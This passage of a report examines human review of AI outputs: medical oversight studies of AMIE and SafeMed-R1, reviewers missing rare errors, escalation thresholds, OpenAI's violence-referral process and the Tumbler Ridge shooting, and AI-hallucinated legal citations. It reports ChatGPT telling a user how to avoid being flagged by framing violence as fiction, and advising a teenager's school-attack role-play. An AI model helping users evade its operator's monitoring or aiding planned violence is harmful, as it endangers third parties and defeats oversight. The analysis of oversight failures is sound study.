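The overseeing doctors did less well when they edited the diagnosis. The independent raters judged AMIE's list of possible diagnoses to be less appropriate after editing in 13 scenarios and more appropriate in only 4. In 26 of the 60 scenarios, they thought the overseeing doctor had not edited the patient message appropriately. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, against 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the other clinicians, so an editor had more chances to make a correct diagnosis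 worse than to fix a wrong one. The raters may also have undervalued some edits, because their scoring forms measured added safety warnings poorly. Even so, the result gives some support to a narrow first stage, in which reviewers correct invented facts and add missing warnings but send doubts about the diagnosis to someone else.

The overseeing doctors could judge only what the interviewer had asked about, and they complained in interviews that they couldn't contact the patient directly. Each scenario came with ten "red flag" symptoms worth asking about. AMIE covered 64% of them and the human groups 40% and 52%, although no good clinician would ask about all ten every time. Oversight took about 60% as long as a complete text consultation in an earlier study, a modest saving. All the researchers worked for Google apart from one at Harvard, and none of the patients was real.

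### AMIE with real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE on 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. This time AMIE was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

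Seven board-certified internal medicine physicians took turns as safety supervisors, with one watching each conversation live on a video call while the patient shared their screen. The supervisor had to interrupt if there was an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. An attentive layperson could apply most of these criteria, but the one about clinical harm takes medical judgment. After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

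No supervisor stopped a conversation, but in three cases a supervisor spoke to the patient. One asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two addressed gaps about emergencies, which a generalist can see.

Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also easier cases than a public chatbot's users, because clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and patients knew that someone was watching. Even so, two of the 114 people who began the process raised an excluded concern during the chat, one about pregnancy and one about mental health, because the reason in their records wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A check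 on whether a case falls within a system's limits therefore has to cover the conversation as well as the booking form.

A clinician who had not supervised the chat then examined the patient, in person or by video. The clinic booked 62 of the patients with senior doctors, 26 with residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 12 with nurse practitioners. The clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's transcript and summary first, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to. When a resident saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior doctor who oversaw the final plan. These gaps did less damage than they would in a review of chatbot answers, because the clinician could question and examine the patient.

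Eight weeks later, three internists reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had completed both steps and established each patient's most likely final diagnosis. AMIE had named it, or something very close, in 88 cases and had put it first in 55. In the other 10, AMIE's list didn't include it, yet no supervisor had stopped the chat. The supervisors hadn't necessarily failed, since nobody could have known the final diagnosis during the chat and the patient was about to see a clinician. But a clean safety record is weak evidence that the diagnoses were correct. Raters who didn't know the source judged AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good overall as the clinicians', though the clinicians' plans were more practical and less costly.

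This arrangement comes close to two-stage review, but it is a poor test of a generalist first reviewer because the first reviewers were fully qualified internists, and more than a third of the patients were booked with clinicians who had less training. Having a physician watch every chat is also far too expensive for routine use, and the researchers themselves call the method "resource intensive".

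### SafeMed-R1 and a yes-or-no first pass

Ding and colleagues used clinicians at a different point, to check material before using it to train SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical language model. The items were exam-style questions, each with an answer and a written chain of reasoning, rather than requests from people waiting for medical advice. The team recruited 160 physicians from 14 specialties for two months. Of these, 47% were first- or second-year residents, 43% were residents in their third year or beyond, and 10% were chief medical officers.

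In the first pass, a physician scored each question-and-answer pair 1 or 0. A 1 meant that the answer was accurate, relevant and complete enough for clinical use. A 0 covered everything else, including factual errors, vague answers and questions with more than one right option. The form had no separate question about harm, so a 0 on its own didn't distinguish a dangerous answer from a badly worded one. That matters little for training data, because a bad item is revised or removed either way. Reviewers of a health chatbot would need the distinction, because a dangerous answer may call for a warning to the patient, while a vague one can wait for an edit.

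In the second pass, licensed experts scored the reasoning for medical accuracy, structure, completeness, terminology and clinical usefulness, and rewrote any item that fell short of full marks. Only 0.44% of items scored zero for medical accuracy, but 5.8% did for structure and 5.4% for completeness. The experts mostly added missing steps and information. The researchers call structure and completeness the bottleneck because about 94% of items scored only 1 on each, but 1 is the top mark for both in their scoring guide, so the weakness is smaller than they suggest.

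In a third check, another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, tried each question up to five times. The 6.4% of questions it failed every time went to a panel, where at least two licensed clinicians reviewed each one and removed or rewrote it if the experts couldn't agree.

Of 362,130 candidate items, 311,088 were kept, each approved by at least two clinicians. That is about 3,900 approvals per physician, or roughly 90 every working day for two months. Ding and colleagues report how often reviewers changed items but not how many errors the reviewers missed, so the study can't show whether junior doctors made good first reviewers.

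Another part of the same study gives some cause for doubt. Five first- and second-year residents and the finished model answered the same 30 medication-safety cases, including the one about yellow vision. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. They found no significant difference in medical correctness, but gave the model a median of 5 out of 5 for medication safety and the residents a 4. The sample was small, the researchers were testing their own model, and recognising a mistake is usually easier than writing a perfect answer. Still, almost half of the people who checked the training items had the same level of training as these residents, and a first reviewer may well know less about drug safety than the model does.

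### Why first reviewers miss errors

AI-drafted replies to patients offer a direct test of human checking, because doctors can read and change them before they are sent. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

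These doctors knew more medicine than most first reviewers would, but they were clearing a simulated inbox, and someone whose only job is to look for dangers might do better. If a nurse did no better than they did, two thirds of the unsafe answers in a funnel would go out without a second review.

Fluent writing is one likely cause. A junior colleague's writing often shows when they are out of their depth, but a language model's usually doesn't. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." Her team analysed more than 146,000 patient-portal conversations in primary care, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)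 adds that errors and superfluous detail gave doctors more editing to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that smooth prose itself makes people check less, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Automation bias is better documented, though not in every setting. Doctors at the Dutch hospital started from the AI draft for 58% of 919 messages, and they kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and likewise found that, in live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing.

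A doctor can edit a draft heavily, for instance by shortening it or making it warmer, and still leave an error in. When the Dutch doctors kept a good part of a draft, they typically kept about 86% of its words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the pattern of use as a sign that the tool is safe, but they measured time and word overlap, and neither shows whether a mistake reached a patient.

Rarity is another cause of misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for target objects in artificial images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Habit seems to be part of the explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people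 who rarely find anything can start answering "nothing there" too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

Expertise doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe found that expert mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a session where it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners are susceptible too.

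In the worked example 1 answer in 100 is unsafe, which matches the rare condition in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is loose, because spotting an object in a picture is a different task from following an argument in a paragraph. Rarity can't explain why doctors missed errors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, since 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty. Those doctors had to recognise that a sentence was wrong, whereas people searching a baggage scan know a target when they see it. Doctors could miss an even larger share of errors in a real inbox, where errors may be rarer.

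A safer model makes the first reviewer's job harder for the same reason, although patients still benefit overall. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when half of the images contain one, and 3 of 10 when 1% do.

The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and tell people after each image whether they had been right. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a related idea, adding images of known cancers to those being screened, and found that it was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

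An organisation could copy the bursts by regularly giving its nurses a batch of answers with known errors and immediately telling them which verdicts were right. However, false alarms rose along with detections.

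## Escalation: deciding which cases reach the specialist

An organisation that trains its nurses to flag more answers also gives its pharmacologist more work. In a funnel, the flagging rule determines the specialist's workload and which dangers the specialist can catch.

### What sends a case up

A written trigger is a feature of a case that sends it to the specialist whatever the reviewer thinks, such as a pregnant patient, a baby under three months, or any question about combining two medicines. The hard stops in Utah's acne pilot are triggers of this kind. A trigger works even if the nurse doesn't understand the danger. The nurse saw nothing wrong with the spironolactone reply, but that last trigger would have sent it to the specialist anyway.

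Triggers fail when nobody anticipated the danger or when the case looks ordinary. Fortune (2026) reported on a woman in Seoul whom police accuse of killing two men with drugged drinks. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the questions she had asked ChatGPT were factual and wouldn't raise the alarm that a statement about self-harm would.

Reviewers can escalate cases that the list leaves out, but they only escalate what worries them. In Biro and colleagues' inbox experiment, doctors missed most of the faulty drafts, and nearly all the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. Doubt has some value, since the less experienced nurses in the Sydney hospital asked for optional checks more often. But a nurse whose flags keep coming back marked "fine" will probably start flagging less.

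To learn what triggers and doubt miss, the organisation needs the specialist to read a random sample of the answers that nobody flagged. In the worked example, the nurse passes 9,425 answers, of which 20 are unsafe. A pharmacologist who reads 300 of them and recognises every error still has a slightly better than even chance of finding no unsafe answers. Finding none in 300 is compatible with up to about 1% of the passed answers, or 94, being unsafe. Reading one in ten would turn up at least one unsafe answer about seven times in eight, but it would take more than seven hours, compared with four and a half for all the flagged answers.

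Specialist time limits all of these rules. A pharmacologist with five hours can read about 640 answers at 28 seconds each. If the triggers send up 2,000, most will wait, and the order of the queue matters as much as the triggers do. The organisation also has to decide what happens to cases that nobody reaches in time. The cataract chatbot brought in a second doctor after three hours. Releasing unread cases at a deadline treats them as if the nurse had passed them.

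### Where to set the threshold

Suppose each answer gives the nurse an impression of danger, and the nurse flags every answer for which that impression is above some threshold. Unsafe answers seem more dangerous on average, but some safe answers seem more dangerous than some unsafe ones. If the strength of the impression follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, we can use the nurse's results in the worked example (80% of unsafe answers flagged, 5% of safe ones) to calculate how the same nurse would do with a higher or lower threshold.

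| Instruction to the nurse | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe answers released unread | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear dangers | 56 | 99 | 44 | 1.2 |
| As in the worked example | 80 | 495 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Flag at the slightest worry | 95 | 1,980 | 5 | 16 |

Moving from the first instruction to the second catches 24 more unsafe answers but adds 396 needless flags, or about 17 for each additional unsafe answer caught. Moving from the second to the third catches 15 more but adds 1,485 needless flags, or 99 for each.

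Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm from a needless escalation, C, and the harm from missing a dangerous case, H. A reviewer who puts the chance of danger at p should escalate when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is above C/(C + H). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless escalation, the reviewer should escalate anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Needlessly escalating a medical answer takes only half a minute of a pharmacologist's time, so the threshold should be low. C is much larger when escalation means sending the police to someone's home.

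A lower threshold does little to catch dangers the nurse can't perceive. If ten unsafe answers look the same as safe ones to the nurse, flagging a fifth of everything that looks safe will catch about two of them. A trigger or a better-trained reviewer would catch more.

Better judgment can also reduce false alarms without missing more real cases. In November 2026, OpenAI released a program that scans images for child sexual abuse. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images and still found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Human reviewers had less work, and each flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive.

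### How OpenAI reviews conversations about violence

OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT conversations that suggest violence is the best documented escalation chain at an AI company. The company described it in an April 2026 post, *Our commitment to community safety*.

The chain begins with software that looks for signs that a user is breaking the rules or may do harm. It includes classifiers that sort content into categories, models that reason about a conversation, and tools that compare files with known material.

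A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation in context, including what came before it and how the user has behaved over time. OpenAI limits this reviewer's access to the user's information to protect privacy. The reviewer can find that the user broke the rules, dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, or send it up for more detailed review. If a violation merits a ban, OpenAI closes the user's account, looks for their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

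At OpenAI, the small share of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation. Staff assess the level of risk using structured criteria, which OpenAI's post doesn't list. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time.

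Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had described a simpler chain. A small team trained on the company's usage policies reviewed the conversations and could ban accounts. OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The post's account of these reviews didn't mention outside experts.

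Reviewers in this chain judge how dangerous the user is more than how good the AI's answer was, so the chain is only a partial model for the nurse and the pharmacologist. Unlike a pharmacologist checking a drug interaction, these reviewers cannot look up whether a teenager who writes about shooting people will do it. They can also correctly decide that a user is harmless without asking whether ChatGPT should have replied as it did.

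Otherwise, people read only what the software flags. The April post doesn't mention random reading of unflagged conversations. Reading a random sample would show OpenAI how much its software misses, but staff would then see the private conversations of people who had given no cause for concern. An organisation checking drug advice can sample its answers with far less intrusion, particularly if it removes patients' names first.

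Some kind of filter is unavoidable at large scale. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users express suicidal intent in a given week, or about 1.2 million people. Spending one minute a week on each of them would take 500 people working full time.

OpenAI treats self-harm differently from threats to others. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Since May 2026 adults have been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to contact instead, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Software flags the conversation, and a small team reviews it, aiming to finish within an hour. If the team finds a serious concern, the contact receives a short notice without any of the chat. When the reviewers are wrong, this notice does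 much less damage than a police visit, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold for sending it. The steps before the notice can still fail. A report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the teen version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

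### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after she described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

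OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later said the activity hadn't met the standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had told her on that account how to avoid being flagged again by presenting violent scenarios as fiction.

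On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. The attack injured 27 people.

Most of the chain had worked in June. The software flagged the conversations, and the case was escalated until a dozen people were debating it. It stopped at the last threshold, for calling the police, so a more cautious first reviewer would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly, because the attack was eight months away and a test of imminent risk isn't designed to catch a danger that develops that slowly.

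OpenAI also lacked information that the police had. The Wall Street Journal reported that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A referral would have let the police consider the messages alongside that history. It is impossible to know whether this would have prevented the killings, and earlier police interventions had no lasting effect.

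After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. Later in February, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that mental health and behavioural experts "now" helped it assess difficult cases. The company had also relaxed its criteria, so a user could qualify for referral without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new rules. It also set up a direct point of contact with the RCMP, according to The Next Web (2026).

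The "now" implies that such experts had no regular place in the chain in June 2025. If so, a dozen employees argued over whether a teenager's violent writing was fantasy or intent without the specialists best placed to judge it. The promise to refer the same account today is harder to assess, because OpenAI's April post still made imminent risk a condition of referral, and the company hasn't explained how messages written eight months before an attack would meet that test. It is also much easier to write a rule that catches a case after the outcome is known.

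In a letter dated April 23, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Reuters, *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police*, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school filed further complaints on September 2. Bond (2026) describes their claims and the company's reply in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

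The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team concluded in June 2025 that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. According to the September complaints, the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. They allege this "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

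Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part. His denial, as Bond quotes it, doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

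Other reporting supports the claim that staff disagreed, but not the claim about Lehane. The Indian newspaper Mint, summarising another Wall Street Journal investigation, described a meeting in the summer of 2025 where OpenAI staff used about ten cases to work out their criteria. The investigations team wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more user privacy, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed internally. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, OpenAI's Brian Fishman told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgment calls. That summary puts the Tumbler Ridge shooting in the wrong month, so it is a weak source for the details.

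If the plaintiffs are right that public relations staff overruled trained investigators, OpenAI needs to protect its specialists' judgment from other departments. If, as the company says, lawyers and investigators applied a narrow test as written, the problem was the test, and OpenAI may have largely fixed it already.

The courts haven't settled this. In September, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that Eby said OpenAI had walked away from mediation. British Columbia's government is now suing too.

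On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations made public, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions on weapons. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court is due to release the conversations on December 8. The judge said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The lawsuits are therefore also about whether the AI's answers were acceptable, which concerned OpenAI's reviewers less.

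### From a few dozen referrals a year to hundreds

Before the criteria changed, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint's summary. On October 30, 2026, it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times as many as before. ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so user growth can't explain much of the increase. A lower threshold probably explains most of it, though better detection and a rise in violent conversations may have contributed.

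The higher number doesn't show that the new threshold is better. OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to arrests or charges.

Two cases discussed in the 2025 meeting show how hard it is to decide which users to report to the police. OpenAI had reported a Tennessee teenager whose chats looked like preparations for an attack on a school. It did not report a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and who uploaded a map of his school and photos of himself with a gun. According to Mint's summary, ChatGPT played along for hours and advised him on where to enter the building. OpenAI's staff knew of no violence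 by the Texas teenager since then, so the decision may have spared a family a frightening police visit, but OpenAI may also have been lucky.

Some of the later referrals look well founded. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

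The Brazilian case that OpenAI cited is less clear. Over about two months, a 36-year-old farmer told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed the messages to the FBI, which passed them to Brazil's authorities. A BBC News Brasil report, published in Turkish as *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*, says that officers arrested him on June 19, one day before what they believed was his deadline for killing the boy. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August because the investigation had taken so long. Prosecutors had not charged him, and he denies wanting to hurt his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. If the police are right, the referral may have saved the boy's life, but under Brazilian law planning a crime is not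 normally an offence until someone begins to carry it out.

### Innocent people and private conversations

Lowering the threshold means flagging more people who would never hurt anyone. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, made this objection in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He cited automated searches for child abuse images that caught parents who had photographed their children in the bath, and no-fly lists that barred innocent travellers.

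The objection is strong because real attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and that a company's software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. The software then flags about 80,000 innocent people, and only about one flagged user in 890 is dangerous. Human review can remove most of the innocent ones. But even if only one innocent user in a million is reported to the police, the police will visit about nine innocent people for every real attacker. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be better or worse. The example shows why a company can't send flags straight to the police, and why its specialists have to be very accurate before it can lower the last threshold much.

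OpenAI has made a version of this argument, saying that reporting too often can itself do harm, particularly when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home. In April 2026, a French police unit arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. According to the news aggregator Particle News, officers found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case, but the man, who had a history of psychiatric problems, was hospitalized against his will. It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm or help for someone who needed it.

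The privacy argument applies even when the flags are accurate. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, accepted that the wish to hold someone responsible for Tumbler Ridge was understandable, but argued that making chatbot companies answerable for reporting private conversations to the police creates its own risks (Geist, 2026). People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. If they expect a stranger to read those conversations, some of those who most need to talk may stop, and the company would no longer see their warning signs.

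Who should set the threshold is a separate question from privacy. Leyton-Brown worries about false flags, but he thinks society has a right to regulate these decisions and shouldn't leave them to companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. A company risks lawsuits when it misses an attacker and lost trust when it reports an innocent user, but it may not weigh those mistakes as the public would.

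Steps short of calling the police ease the conflict somewhat. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. The October changes also allow ChatGPT to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. In June 2025, the company mainly had to choose between banning the account and calling the police. It banned the account, and Van Rootselaar carried on where the company could not see. A parent's alert would have been a poor safeguard in a family like hers, but many flagged teenagers have parents who could help.

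OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. To judge whether OpenAI's threshold is right, outsiders would need to know how many referrals were unnecessary and how many dangerous users its reviewers cleared. Rijo notes that the company hasn't yet committed to publishing even the number of referrals by country.

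## What gets lost in the handoff

OpenAI's staff had no way of knowing that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home. But when one reviewer passes a case to another inside the same organisation, the first reviewer or the software usually has the information that the second is missing.

### What has to travel with a case

A pharmacologist who receives only the chatbot's reply, "yes, most people can take both", can't judge it, because the names of the drugs are in the woman's question. Like the nurse, the pharmacologist needs the whole conversation and the woman's records. Some of this is lost when the review screen shows only the reply, when the list of medicines is in another system, or when a summary replaces the conversation. Google's AMIE, for example, left a patient's abdominal pain out of its summary.

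The pharmacologist also needs to know who wrote which words, since the chatbot may have drafted the reply and the nurse may have added the line about the rash. Pasting text from one program into another removes any record of this, and later edits make it harder to infer from the text itself. The model version matters too, because an organisation that finds one bad answer about potassium will want to search the other answers from that version.

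It is harder to pass on what the nurse checked. If the software records a verdict as a single click, "pass" can mean that the nurse looked up the two drugs, or that she looked for emergency symptoms and never thought about the drugs. In the worked example, the gate sends the pharmacologist 9,425 passed answers, 20 of them unsafe. If the nurse had marked 600 of them "drug combination not checked", and 10 of the 20 unsafe answers were among those, one marked answer in 60 would be unsafe, against about one in 880 of the rest. The pharmacologist could read the marked ones in under five hours. In a funnel, the mark would have to escalate the answer to the pharmacologist. The funnel would then release about 19 unsafe answers instead of 28, but would take roughly twice the specialist time.

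Doubts are lost most easily. A nurse who thinks "probably fine, but I've never seen these two together" has to choose between two buttons, and neither records the doubt. By the time the pharmacologist wonders about the combination, the nurse may have gone home.

The last thing to pass on is a clear request. "Please review" might mean check the drugs, check the tone or approve the whole reply. A vague request also leaves it unclear who is responsible for the case. The case can also go to the wrong person. In AMIE's Boston study, some transcripts went to residents instead of the senior doctors in charge.

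### Lacey v. State Farm: nobody said that AI had written it

Much of the best-documented evidence of these losses comes from American courts, where lawyers have had to explain under oath how false material got into their filings. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented a woman suing her insurer in federal court in California. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on the judge's behalf. In April 2025 he asked both sides for short briefs on whether he should privately inspect documents that State Farm was withholding.

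Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial, so he emailed K&L Gates an outline of the argument. He had researched it partly with AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini) but didn't say so. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know, "nor did they ask him", Wilner wrote in his order, which ABA Journal summarises in *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*.

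Three lawyers each assumed that someone else had checked the citations in the outline or would check them, and nobody did. An associate at K&L Gates, who wrote most of the brief, said under oath that he verified the cases he found himself but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, trusted its standards and believed that someone there had already checked the outline's cases. Copeland assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check the citations. A K&L Gates partner, who read the draft for its general argument, assumed that the check would happen at the filing stage, which Ellis George had agreed to handle.

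About 9 of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong. Some only had the wrong page number, several included quotations the courts never wrote, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

Wilner discovered the problem because he was interested enough in the cited decisions to look them up. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon about two that he couldn't verify. About two hours later they filed a new version that replaced those two citations but still contained roughly half a dozen other AI errors. The associate thanked him and described the two references as inadvertent. Wilner had reported the errors he happened to find, but the lawyers treated his email as a complete list. The partner later said he had been confident that there were no other errors, and had attributed the two mostly to formatting problems during filing.

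Either reviewer of a chatbot's reply could wrongly assume that the other has checked all of it. For example, a nurse may send a reply to a pharmacologist, who reads and corrects only one sentence before returning it, and the nurse may then take the rest as approved. Both reviewers therefore need to record what they checked when they pass a case to each other.

Wilner learned about the AI only after he had demanded sworn explanations. He rejected the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

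K&L Gates already blocked its lawyers from AI research tools until they had completed training, and none of those who worked on the brief had access. This did not protect against AI text that a trusted colleague sent by email. A ban on AI inside one team has the same gap whenever the team receives work from another.

A label on the outline would probably have helped, since the associate was already checking the cases he didn't take on trust. But it might not have, because many of the radiologists given false mammogram ratings followed them even though they believed the ratings came from an AI product.

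The lawyers argued that most of the false citations were attached to correct statements of law. Wilner found this a weak excuse, but it helps explain why several experienced lawyers missed the errors. Someone checking whether the brief's argument made sense would have found that it did. Only looking up each case would have exposed the errors. Law is easier than medicine in this respect, because a citation can be checked against a definitive source.

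### Sullivan & Cromwell: a check that missed

People at Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, did check the citations in an emergency motion the firm filed in a New York bankruptcy court on April 9, 2026. The firm represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. A week later, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented an opposing party, pointed out false material in the motion. They said it quoted words that did not appear in the relevant chapter of the bankruptcy code and misquoted or misidentified several decisions, according to City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI ‘hallucinations’ in bankruptcy case*.

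Andrew Dietderich, who leads the firm's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge in a letter dated April 18, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reprints. He admitted that lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies, and that a separate review of the citations had missed both the AI errors and others that seemed to come wholly or partly from people.

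The firm gave its lawyers clear instructions. They must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and in that training, the firm teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every answer and citation independently.

The letter came with a list of about 40 corrections to the motion and related filings, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). They included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases. Not all of the corrections were for AI errors. Some were to formatting, and Dietderich said a second look at the other filings had found only human errors.

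He didn't explain why the review failed. The letter didn't name the AI program either, as a Reuters report in Carrier Management noted, and it left open whether the people checking the citations knew that AI had been involved. If they didn't, the firm may also have lost track of where the text came from. Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, suspects that people edit more lightly when a text reaches them looking finished, though he says he doesn't know how the firm works. A simpler explanation is that the review was weak whoever had written the text, which seems probable because it also missed ordinary human errors. In that case, telling the reviewers about the AI might not have helped.

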